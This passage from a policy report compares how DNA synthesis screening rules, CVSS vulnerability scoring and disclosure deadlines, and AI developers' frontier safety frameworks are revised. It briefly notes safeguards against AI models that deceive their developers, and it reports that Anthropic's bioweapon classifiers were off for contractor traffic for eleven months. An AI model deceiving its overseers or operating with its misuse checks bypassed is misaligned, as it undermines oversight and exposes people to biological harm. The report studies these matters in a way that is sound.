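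Laboratories could still look for such a statement on a supplier's website before buying, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025) advised. Nobody appears to have surveyed how many did. The statements also contain little information about how well the suppliers screened. Still, leaving the old text in place probably caused less disruption than NIH did by withdrawing its instructions for the 2024 dual-use policy within two days of the same order.

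The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 549 days after the order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stronger system. Funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that NIST has verified. Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of concerning sequences and test suppliers itself. The penalties for researchers and institutions are much the same as those in the July policy on high-risk research.

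As of early December 2026, the new US policy isn't yet fully in force. It phases in over 340 days, ending in October 2027. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary checks to verified ones but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use but doesn't require them to.

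Privately funded customers are also outside the policy. A supplier that serves both groups may screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI notes that, according to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards.

### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 January. The bill would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make them, to people in the United States. The Department of Commerce would have a year after enactment to write binding rules.

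The bill is unusually specific about how to keep those rules current. Commerce would maintain a federal list of sequences of concern and review it regularly. The public could propose changes through a docket that protects confidential information. Officials could use an expedited procedure to add a sequence provisionally, perhaps after software had found it in new scientific papers or a company had reported it. Commerce would also have to review and update the regulations themselves at least every two years.

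HHS has the same two-year deadline for the select agent list and regularly misses it. A late review would do less damage under this bill, because officials could change the list of sequences without rewriting the regulations. But the bill sets no deadline for Commerce to confirm or drop a provisional entry, and no criteria for removing one. The list could fill up with entries that officials added in a hurry and never revisited. Provisional entries could instead lapse after, say, six months unless Commerce gave reasons for keeping them.

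Suppliers would have to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the requirements. It would include audits and adversarial tests at random intervals, in which testers try to get past the screening. A company that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. Courts could also impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on a company. Losing approved status would probably hurt a large supplier more than the damages, since recipients of federal funds could no longer buy from it.

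The bill would also address orders that a customer splits between suppliers. No supplier can see the whole order from its own records, so suppliers would submit information about possible sequences of concern to a shared system designed to protect customers' privacy. Most customers are legitimate and shouldn't have to prove it again with every order, so the same regulations would allow quicker review for universities with good records and exempt clearly harmless products.

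Another part of the bill would create a "biotechnology governance sandbox" at NIST. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting where officials and companies try out a product or a rule before adopting it widely. There, NIST would test biosecurity tools and work with outside experts on "appropriate levels and methods of governance". For instance, it could send several companies the same test orders under two versions of a rule, then compare how many dangerous sequences were caught and how many harmless orders were delayed under each version. This is close to what Evans and colleagues meant by treating governance as an experiment.

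Some regulatory sandboxes temporarily exempt participants from existing rules, but the bill doesn't give NIST that power, so its sandbox would be more like a test laboratory. The bill gives OSTP 90 days to assess federal biosecurity oversight and plan improvements, and another 90 to start carrying them out, while NIST would have a year to set up the sandbox. OSTP must consider any promising ideas from the sandbox, but could be six months into the reforms before it opens. NIST would report the results to the Secretary of Commerce each year, but wouldn't have to publish them.

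Neither the bill nor a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, appears to have passed by early December 2026. If they are still pending when the current Congress ends in January, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the next Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in its term.

### The European proposal

The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would apply to the whole EU market from the start. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU to screen orders, and it also covers benchtop machines. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

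The potential fines in the EU are much larger than those in the Senate bill. For a single violation, a company with annual revenue of $200 million could face a fine of $10 million in Europe, compared with damages of $750,000 in the United States. But the US bill has one department run the whole system, while the EU would divide enforcement among 27 member states. Two national authorities could audit similar suppliers and reach different conclusions unless they shared tests and standards.

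Britain has so far relied on guidance. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* dates from October 2024 and has no enforcement mechanism like the US funding condition. Epstein and colleagues explain that it defines sequences of concern by reference to current and future versions of Britain's lists of regulated agents. This helps keep the guidance current, because it changes whenever officials change a list, but any delay in updating the lists also delays the guidance.

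### Quick standards and enforceable rules

Technical standards are another way to keep up. These are detailed specifications that experts agree on, often outside government, and they can change without a new law. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes how AI protein design exposed gaps in screening software, which developers then patched. They didn't have to wait for a new regulation.

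Standards can also make screening more repeatable than most other decisions that biosecurity frameworks call for. Researchers can run the same sequences through several screening programs and count the errors. NIST published such a comparison in 2025, according to *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid*. Nobody seems to have tested committees that review dual-use research in this way. Mehta and Hopkins argue that without reliable measurements, a screening mandate could become paperwork that adds little security.

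Standards written by experts can still be slow to change. Eight years passed between the first two versions of the IGSC protocol, though people could update the database and software more often. Standards also depend on who writes them. In 2009 two of the largest DNA manufacturers proposed a cheaper system that would check orders automatically against a preselected, continually updated list, with no human review. Critics said it was less effective than what many companies already did, and its proponents withdrew it within months. The industry corrected itself that time, but the pressure to cut costs has since grown because DNA has become much cheaper while experts' time has not.

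Suppliers can also ignore a voluntary standard, and a customer with bad intentions needs to find only one that does. Monrad, Janika and Tessa at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even then, up to one supplier in five might not. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), they say that public disclosures should leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers are weak. NIST could still publish its test methods, overall results and reasons for changing a standard, but it should probably keep a supplier's specific failures confidential while the supplier fixes them.

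Public rules are better at making everyone comply, and they give people outside the industry a say. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so Mehta and Hopkins warn that established suppliers may shape the rules to suit themselves. Public comment and published reasons offer some protection against this, but they also take time. A list that officials can change only through full rule-making will often be out of date.

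The best arrangement is probably for a law to specify who must screen, what happens if they don't, and when officials must review the system, while standards set details such as the minimum length, the matching method and the test sequences. Ordinary changes to the standards should have a short comment period, and urgent ones should take effect immediately. The Senate bill mostly follows this pattern and specifies no minimum length. The November policy gives NIST a similar technical role but appears to fix the 50-nucleotide threshold itself, although the length is one of the details that have become outdated fastest. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, but the day after it came out, Monrad and colleagues wrote that recent technical advances required changes to screening.

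Either approach depends on NIST having the staff to do the work. The November policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", so after a budget cut, suppliers could still be legally required to use verified tools even if NIST had no staff to verify new versions.

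## Scoring and disclosing software vulnerabilities

NIST has already fallen behind on another security task. In 2024 it built up a long backlog of unanalysed entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), its public catalogue of software flaws that attackers could use.

A report of a software flaw is hazardous information. The people who maintain the software need the details to fix it, but an attacker could use the same details against everyone who runs it. Unlike a toxin's gene sequence, these details usually become less hazardous with time. Once the maintainers have released a patch and people have installed it, the details do little harm and help other programmers avoid the same mistake. People who find flaws therefore argue much more about when to publish than about whether to. They also handle tens of thousands of cases a year, so they can measure things that biosecurity committees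 have to guess.

### From eight answers to a score

Maintainers and users need to know which flaws to fix first, and most start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It belongs to FIRST, a US-based nonprofit whose members respond to security incidents. An assessor answers set questions about a flaw, and a public method turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores below 4 are low severity, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

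Suppose a program for reading documents has a flaw. If someone opens a specially made file, its author can see that person's other documents. Version 3.1 of CVSS has eight basic questions:

| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where must the attack come from? (Attack Vector) | The user's own computer | 0.55 |
| Does it need unusual conditions? | No | 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 |
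| Must another person do something? (User Interaction) | Yes, open the file | 0.62 |
| Does the harm reach beyond the flawed component? (Scope) | No | – |
| How much private data could leak? | A lot | 0.56 |
| Could the attacker change data? | No | 0 |
| Could the attacker stop the system working? | No | 0 |

The first four values measure how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83. The last three measure the harm: 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 3.60. The total is 5.43, which rounds up to 5.5 under the scoring rules, so the flaw is rated medium severity. FIRST's experts chose the constants so that the results would fit their own ranking of real flaws.

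Another assessor might reason that the file arrives by email, so the attack comes over the network. That choice has a value of 0.85 instead of 0.55, which raises the score to 6.5. The official guidance points to the lower value, because the attack works only when someone opens the file. A third assessor might add that the program should have been sealed off from the user's other documents, so the harm extends beyond the program. A slightly different formula then applies and gives a score of 7.4. All three agree about what the flaw does, but the third rates it as high severity, and many organisations have much shorter deadlines for fixing high-severity flaws.

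### Five versions since 2005

Each version answered complaints about earlier practice:

| Version | Released | Main complaint | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2005 | Companies rated flaws on incompatible scales | One open scale |
| 2.0 | June 2007 | Companies using 1.0 reported serious problems, and few outsiders had reviewed it | New questions and formula |
| 3.0 | June 2015 | Quite different flaws got similar scores | Separate questions on accounts and User Interaction, plus Scope |
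| 3.1 | June 2019 | Assessors read the definitions differently and mistook severity for risk | Clearer definitions, same questions |
| 4.0 | November 2023 | Scores were still coarse and suited industrial systems poorly | Finer questions, and labels that show what a score includes |

CVSS 4.0 came out more than eight years after version 3.0, according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). It replaced the simple formula with a ranking. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, and experts compared examples from them. The resulting scores may fit expert judgement better, but people can no longer check them with a pocket calculator.

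CVSS has always had optional questions about current threats and the user's own systems, but most people publish only the basic score. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, attributes this mainly to the time the extra questions take. If an assessor skips them, version 4.0 assumes the worst answers, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. A basic score now carries the label CVSS-B, so readers can at least see that it is incomplete.

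A special interest group inside FIRST writes the revisions to CVSS. Its members include companies that score their own products, such as Red Hat. The group released a draft of version 4.0 for public comment in the summer of 2023. FIRST doesn't appear to have a fixed date for reviewing CVSS, and the gaps between versions have ranged from just over two years to eight.

NIST's *NVD CVSS v4.0 Official Support* explains that the database now displays CVSS version 4.0 data but keeps its existing scores in their original versions. Nobody can convert the old scores automatically, because version 4.0 includes questions that earlier assessors never answered. Scores generally rose between versions 2 and 3, so a company with a rule to fix everything above 7 had more to fix even though its software was no less safe. Assessors publish their answers beside the score as a short string of letters, which INCIBE's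 *CVSS V4.0* describes as a way to show how they reached the score. This makes CVSS more transparent than any of the biosecurity reviews, even though the string doesn't include the assessors' reasons for their answers.

### Testing whether assessors agree

CVSS is supposed to give the same score whoever does the scoring. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) ran the kind of consistency test that RAND's form and the US dual-use rules lack. They reviewed earlier research and talked to three experienced evaluators to find out where scoring might go wrong, then surveyed 196 CVSS users online and had them score common kinds of flaw.

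The participants scored the CVSS metrics Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope inconsistently. They disagreed even about the top two kinds of flaw on a well-known 2022 list of dangerous software weaknesses. They also disagreed about missing precautions, such as a website setting left off, and some doubted that CVSS suited these cases.

The researchers later asked 59 of the participants to score the same flaws again, and 68% of them (about 40 people) gave different severity ratings from the first time. The share of all ratings that changed could be different.

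The survey may overstate the problem, because Wunder and colleagues looked for flaws likely to cause trouble for evaluators, and in ordinary work several people usually contribute to an evaluation. But they found that an assessment takes about five minutes on average, which leaves little time for discussion. Most participants knew about CVSS's weaknesses and still found it useful.

Trained users still disagree on CVSS scores, even though the system has narrow questions, written definitions, a free online calculator and a long history of revision. Committees that have to judge "significant negative societal consequences" will probably disagree more, because that criterion is vaguer. CVSS version 4.0 dropped Scope, which should remove one source of disagreement, but it also split User Interaction into finer grades, which could add another.

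### Severity is not risk

A CVSS score describes how bad an attack could be, not how likely one is. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that about 1.4% of recorded flaws have been used in real attacks. A team that fixed flaws at random would therefore fix about 70 for every one that attackers have used.

Suppose one flaw has a severity score of 9.8 but a 0.1% chance of being used against a company in the next month, while another scores 6.5 and has a 40% chance. A team that sorts by severity would wrongly start with the first flaw. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) recommends that teams also consider evidence of attacks, how exposed a system is, and how much its failure would harm the business.

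Two tools are meant to supply the missing likelihood. FIRST runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses machine learning to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already used. The list is simple and repeatable, but CISA adds a flaw only after someone has been attacked through it. EPSS can give earlier warning, though its estimates change daily and users can't retrace them by hand.

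The US government has moved in this direction. In *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*, Kovacs (2026) reports that a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, tells federal agencies to prioritise flaws by real-world risk, and that CISA stopped publishing its weekly bulletin of new flaws on 28 September.

The 1.4% figure leaves out undetected and future attacks, and some flaws may have escaped attack only because people fixed them quickly. The figure is a good reason to prioritize some fixes, but not to leave the other 98.6% of flaws unfixed.

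### Why finders set deadlines

Someone who finds a flaw could publish it immediately, which alerts users and attackers at the same time. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately and waits for a fix. Google's researchers worked this way for more than a decade and let the maintainer choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero's FAQ (2019, last updated July 2025).

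Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Since 2014 it has given maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days. The team's main reason for these deadlines is that attackers often find the same flaws independently, so users may be in danger while the maintainer delays.

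Project Zero handled 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when it first allowed short extensions, and July 2025. Maintainers fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during an extension of up to 14 days. Project Zero published the remaining 60 (3%) without a fix. One company responded 40% faster over seven years. The figures come from Google and have no comparison group, and companies might have sped up anyway as security became more important to their customers. Still, fixes used to take six months, and the deadline is probably at least part of the reason that 85% came within 90 days.

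One objection to publishing unfixed flaws is that it endangers users. Project Zero replied in 2025 that it rarely publishes a flaw before it is fixed, and that turning one of its reports into a working attack takes so much skill that anyone able to do it could have found another flaw. Companies may also rush to fix flaws with deadlines and neglect worse ones that have none. Project Zero accepts that this happens and hopes more researchers will set deadlines.

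### Revising the 90-day rule

Project Zero has often changed what happens around the deadline:

| From | When details become public | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | After 90 days, or on a fix if earlier | Fixes took too long |
| 2015 | As before, with up to 14 extra days if a fix is close | Some companies' monthly updates fell just after the deadline |
| 2020 | On day 90, whenever the fix arrives | Maintainers needed time for thorough fixes, and users for installing them |
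| 2021 | 30 days after a fix, if it arrives within 90 days | The 2020 rule had not clearly sped up fixes |
| 2025 | As before, but the team announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw | Fixes were slow to reach products that include other companies' software |

The team changed its rule in 2020 partly to make its decisions repeatable. The old rule depended on when a flaw counted as fixed, and Willis (2020) wrote that some companies found the team's decisions on this unpredictable, particularly when they dealt with more than one researcher. The new rule used a set date, so the team no longer had to make that judgement. Willis called it "simple, consistent and fair", and promised to try it for 12 months and then decide whether to keep it.

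The team kept that promise and reported that the trial had fallen short. Companies had not shifted to earlier fixes, and they still worried that details would come out before most users had installed the patch. Willis (2021) therefore announced an explicit 30-day period for installation. The year-long trial had an end date and led to this decision. Willis also expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but no decision followed, and the old periods were still in force in 2025.

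Under the 2025 change, the team would announce that it had reported a flaw, naming the product and the date of the report but nothing that would help someone find the flaw (Willis, 2025). Such an announcement resembles a much weaker form of the attention hazard that Bostrom describes, since people already assume that complicated software has flaws.

Project Zero also publishes its exceptions. The current policy lists five in 12 years, while the 2025 answers list ten extended deadlines among 2,103 cases. Both figures can be right because several of the ten extensions belonged to the same incident.

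### A hundred thousand flaws

AI has since greatly increased the number of known flaws. Each publicly recorded flaw gets an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. KIberblick reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. FIRST had forecast 66,000 for the year, and the catalogue passed that total in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*.

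Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws on one academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The share of flaws that attackers use has stayed near 1.4%, so twice as many flaws still means about twice as many attacked.

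People have not fixed flaws as fast as AI has found them. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, began Project Glasswing, in which it and its partners use its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. By 2 November the project had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic's public ledger covers part of its work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 217 entries there marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of these entries were therefore marked as fixed.

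The true fix rate is higher than the ledger shows, because Anthropic rarely updates it. Garrity himself had traced 442 CVE entries to the company by early November, twice the number of listed fixes (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of the month Anthropic had confirmed 629 fixes among 5,087 flaws, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) counters part of Garrity's criticism by pointing out that the ledger also leaves out what partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. Still, thousands of the flaws that Anthropic has reported are not known to be fixed.

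Checking the reports also takes time. Outside reviewers confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they examined, or 94%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automatic scanning service, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Those results don't contradict the 94%, because the scanning service sends findings that no person has reviewed, which leaves the maintainers to check them.

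### Shorter deadlines

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero returned to its 2020 rule, under which it publishes a vulnerability's details on a fixed day regardless of when the fix arrives. The disclosure period is currently 90 days and will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, attributes the team's policy change to AI. Attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw, and they can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another 30 days only creates "a false sense of secrecy". The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate over each one. It has therefore dropped the 14-day extension and won't make the disclosure date depend on whether a flaw counts as fixed.

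The gain from a shorter deadline depends heavily on how often attackers rediscover flaws. If they have a 1% chance of rediscovering a given flaw each month, attackers will find about 3% of flaws within 90 days and 1% within 30 days. If the chance is 10% a month, those shares are 27% and 10%. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published a rediscovery rate with its new policy. Entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 between early September and early November, which Garrity takes as a sign that others are finding the same flaws first. Some of that increase may be because nobody had updated the ledger earlier.

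AI also weakens Project Zero's earlier defence of publishing unfixed flaws, which relied on the skill and effort needed to turn a report into an attack. The team now says AI has made attackers faster. Publication may give attackers a lot of new information when a flaw has no patch, since a patch would already have revealed most of it. Shorter deadlines will probably mean more flaws are published without a patch, because 15% of past fixes missed even the 90-day limit. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still allows an exception where publication would cause very widespread harm that a delay could help prevent.

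When the team consulted companies that receive many of its reports, they raised this danger and warned that some maintainers might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. The two-stage timetable is a better compromise than the loose expectation of 2021, but companies have only 81 days to prepare for the first cut.

Anthropic announced a cut to its own disclosure deadline three days after Google. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the deadline falls from 90 days to 30 for high and critical severity and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also shortens the wait between a patch and full technical details from 45 days to 30. The company will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

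Unlike Google, Anthropic gives maintainers less time for more severe flaws, which makes sense if they can fix only some flaws quickly. Silvanovich rejects this approach because severity has no effect on whether an attacker will find a flaw. Google's rule is also easier to apply consistently, since two assessors using Anthropic's could set deadlines 15 days apart if they disagree about one answer.

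A deadline also works only if the finder enforces it. Anthropic admits that, contrary to its own policy, it has not yet published some high and critical flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago. It is giving those maintainers another 30 days, which may be kind to volunteers with a long queue of reports. Anthropic also sends suggested fixes and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending many findings to one project. But maintainers who have seen the 90-day deadline pass without publication have less reason to believe the 30-day one.

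### Revising the national database

Google and Anthropic could change their policies with a blog post, but public bodies have to consult many more people. In August 2026 NIST asked for ideas on modernising the NVD to account for AI-assisted research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Karthik Swarnam, a security executive, replied that the current model gives too much weight to technical severity, so many alerts look equally urgent (Mitchell, 2026, *NIST seeks input to modernise vulnerability database*). Three specialists went further in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposing four structural changes to the whole system around CVE.

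CISA has produced a new framework for the CVE programme, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) examines the framework from the point of view of businesses. The NVD depends on the CVE programme for its entries, so NIST may have to fit its own revision around CISA's. Until it does, organisations using the database will be choosing among twice as many flaws as last year, often with severity scores on which two trained assessors might disagree.

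## AI developers' frameworks for dangerous capabilities

Companies that build AI models have their own frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR later counted twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The US policy on high-risk research exempts most computational work, so a developer's framework may be the only one that applies to hazardous biology done entirely on a computer.

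### Capabilities, thresholds and safeguards

The frameworks share a basic design. A developer names a capability that would help people cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. It sets a threshold for how much help would be too much and tests its models against that threshold. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have particular safeguards in place before releasing it and, under some frameworks, before developing it further.

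Some safeguards limit what customers can do with a model. For example, a second AI system, called a classifier, checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could remove those limits.

The trigger is risk-based, since it depends on what somebody could do with the model. Developers can't measure this directly, because they can't let volunteers build a weapon. They have to use safer tests and judge how well the results reflect what someone could actually do.

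### Fifteen versions in under three years

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy most often. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee who runs the policy, propose each change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of every version and most of the reasons. The last column below is an outside judgement, not the company's:

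| Version | Main changes | Reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause unless safeguards are ready | To set an example for others | New |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Arguments replace preset tests; testing every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI research | Tests go out of date, and three months was too rushed | Mostly looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities don't come in neat levels | Mixed |
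| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by staff adds little to the risks in question | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the unilateral promise to pause; adds regular risk reports | One company's restraint can't keep the world safe | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold | Readers could take it two ways | Probably looser |
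| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the log | Tighter |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel weapons | To match the threat more closely | Unclear |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; fewer staff see full risk reports; company must disclose redactions | The threshold is hard to define, and some evidence is very sensitive | Mixed |

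The log and the marked-up copies of most revisions give Anthropic's policy one of the most transparent revision records of any framework for hazardous information. RAND also calls its framework living, but has published no record of versions. However, Anthropic hasn't set a deadline for reviewing its policy, and it can publish a new version on the day that version takes effect.

An early change to Anthropic's framework shows how easily a company can relax its own rules. Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the framework allowed six months. It explained that frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. That is plausible, but a regulator would probably have asked for evidence before doubling the interval.

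The other two companies have revised their frameworks less often:

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta, December 2023 | Four areas of risk, each with four levels | New |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Drops persuasion, keeps only the top two levels and adds a clause about competitors | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind, 1.0, May 2024 | Capability levels for autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research | New |
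| Google DeepMind, 2.0, February 2025 | Adds measures against models that deceive their developers | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation and a fuller risk assessment | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1, April 2026 | Adds a further kind of capability level, stronger security against misuse and a section on governance | Mostly tighter |

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework a "living document" and replaced it 16 months later. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it made the revision to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, attributed version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework to continuing work with outside experts. These announcements don't identify who approved the changes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety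 Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomes the latest version but calls its governance section "thin" and notes that the company still relies mainly on its own judgement.

Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's revision as a clear loosening, because the company had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk and would now release "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. Part of this change is only relabelling. The 2023 limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the 2025 levels describe what a model can do before them, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could pass under either version. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a more serious criticism. It finds the new structure more sensible, but says it "isn't much of a commitment" unless OpenAI specifies how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which it doesn't.

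### Helping a novice make a biological weapon

All three companies have a threshold for models that could help people with little training make biological weapons. Anthropic has changed its threshold twice. The 2023 version applied to models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could do without one. The 2024 version applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2026 version still concerns people with that background but covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

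On a literal reading, a model that helped someone make a crude chemical weapon able to kill a few people might have crossed the 2024 threshold but not the 2026 one. None of the wordings quantifies "significantly", which leaves as much room for disagreement as the undefined terms in the US research policies.

OpenAI's 2025 version has a similar threshold, but measures the help against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline matters because small gains add up. Suppose a company worries about any model that doubles a novice's chance of success, but compares each new model only with the last one. If each model raises the chance by 20%, none comes close to doubling it, but after four models the chance has slightly more than doubled. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons now also has a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023.

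The tests have included virology questions, laboratory problems, and trials with volunteers. For Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, volunteers had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. The difference is large, although producing a working weapon takes much more than a good plan.

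On 22 May 2025, Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took the same precaution two months later for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer.

### When models pass all the tests

This precaution makes sense because the tests are better at ruling out dangerous capabilities than at confirming them. A model that can't answer textbook questions about growing a virus is unlikely to guide a novice through the whole process, but a model that answers them all may still be unable to help someone whose cultures keep dying. Once models get nearly every question right, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a model that is slightly useful to an attacker from one that is extremely useful. The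 developer then has to write a harder test or rely on judgement.

Requiring safeguards when a developer "can't rule out" a danger solves part of this problem, because nobody has to prove that the danger is real. Assessors will probably also reach the same decision more often, since those who disagree about how dangerous a model is may still agree that the tests don't settle the question. However, the approach doesn't help with the next decision, such as when to move from strong safeguards to still stronger ones.

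Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that many safety assessments were never a good guide because they assume attackers need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't get from text. They examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One case of bomb-making is limited evidence about growing viruses, which leaves less room for error. But it is evidence against treating a lack of laboratory training as a reliable barrier, and a developer that relied on that barrier would set its threshold too high.

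By 2026 the uncertainty about novices mattered less because the models had improved so much. Anthropic reports that its model Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Even after improving Fable's biology safeguards, the company still sent requests it considered dual-use, including ones about virology, toxicology and molecular design, to another model, Opus 5. It acknowledged that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and planned to give trusted researchers access. These researchers also have to work through the government's dual-use rules, and they bear much of the burden of a cautious threshold.

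The safeguards also had a gap that revising the threshold would not have fixed. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had been off for contractor traffic from May 2025, the month the stricter safeguards began, to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the company's risk report. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off for contractors, Anthropic's first risk report listed real-time classifiers among its safeguards. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and raised its past estimate of the risk after finding it.

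The gap may have done no harm, because contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, but it lasted eleven months at a company that gives this threat unusual attention. Although the third version of the policy loosened some requirements, it requires Anthropic to report such lapses.

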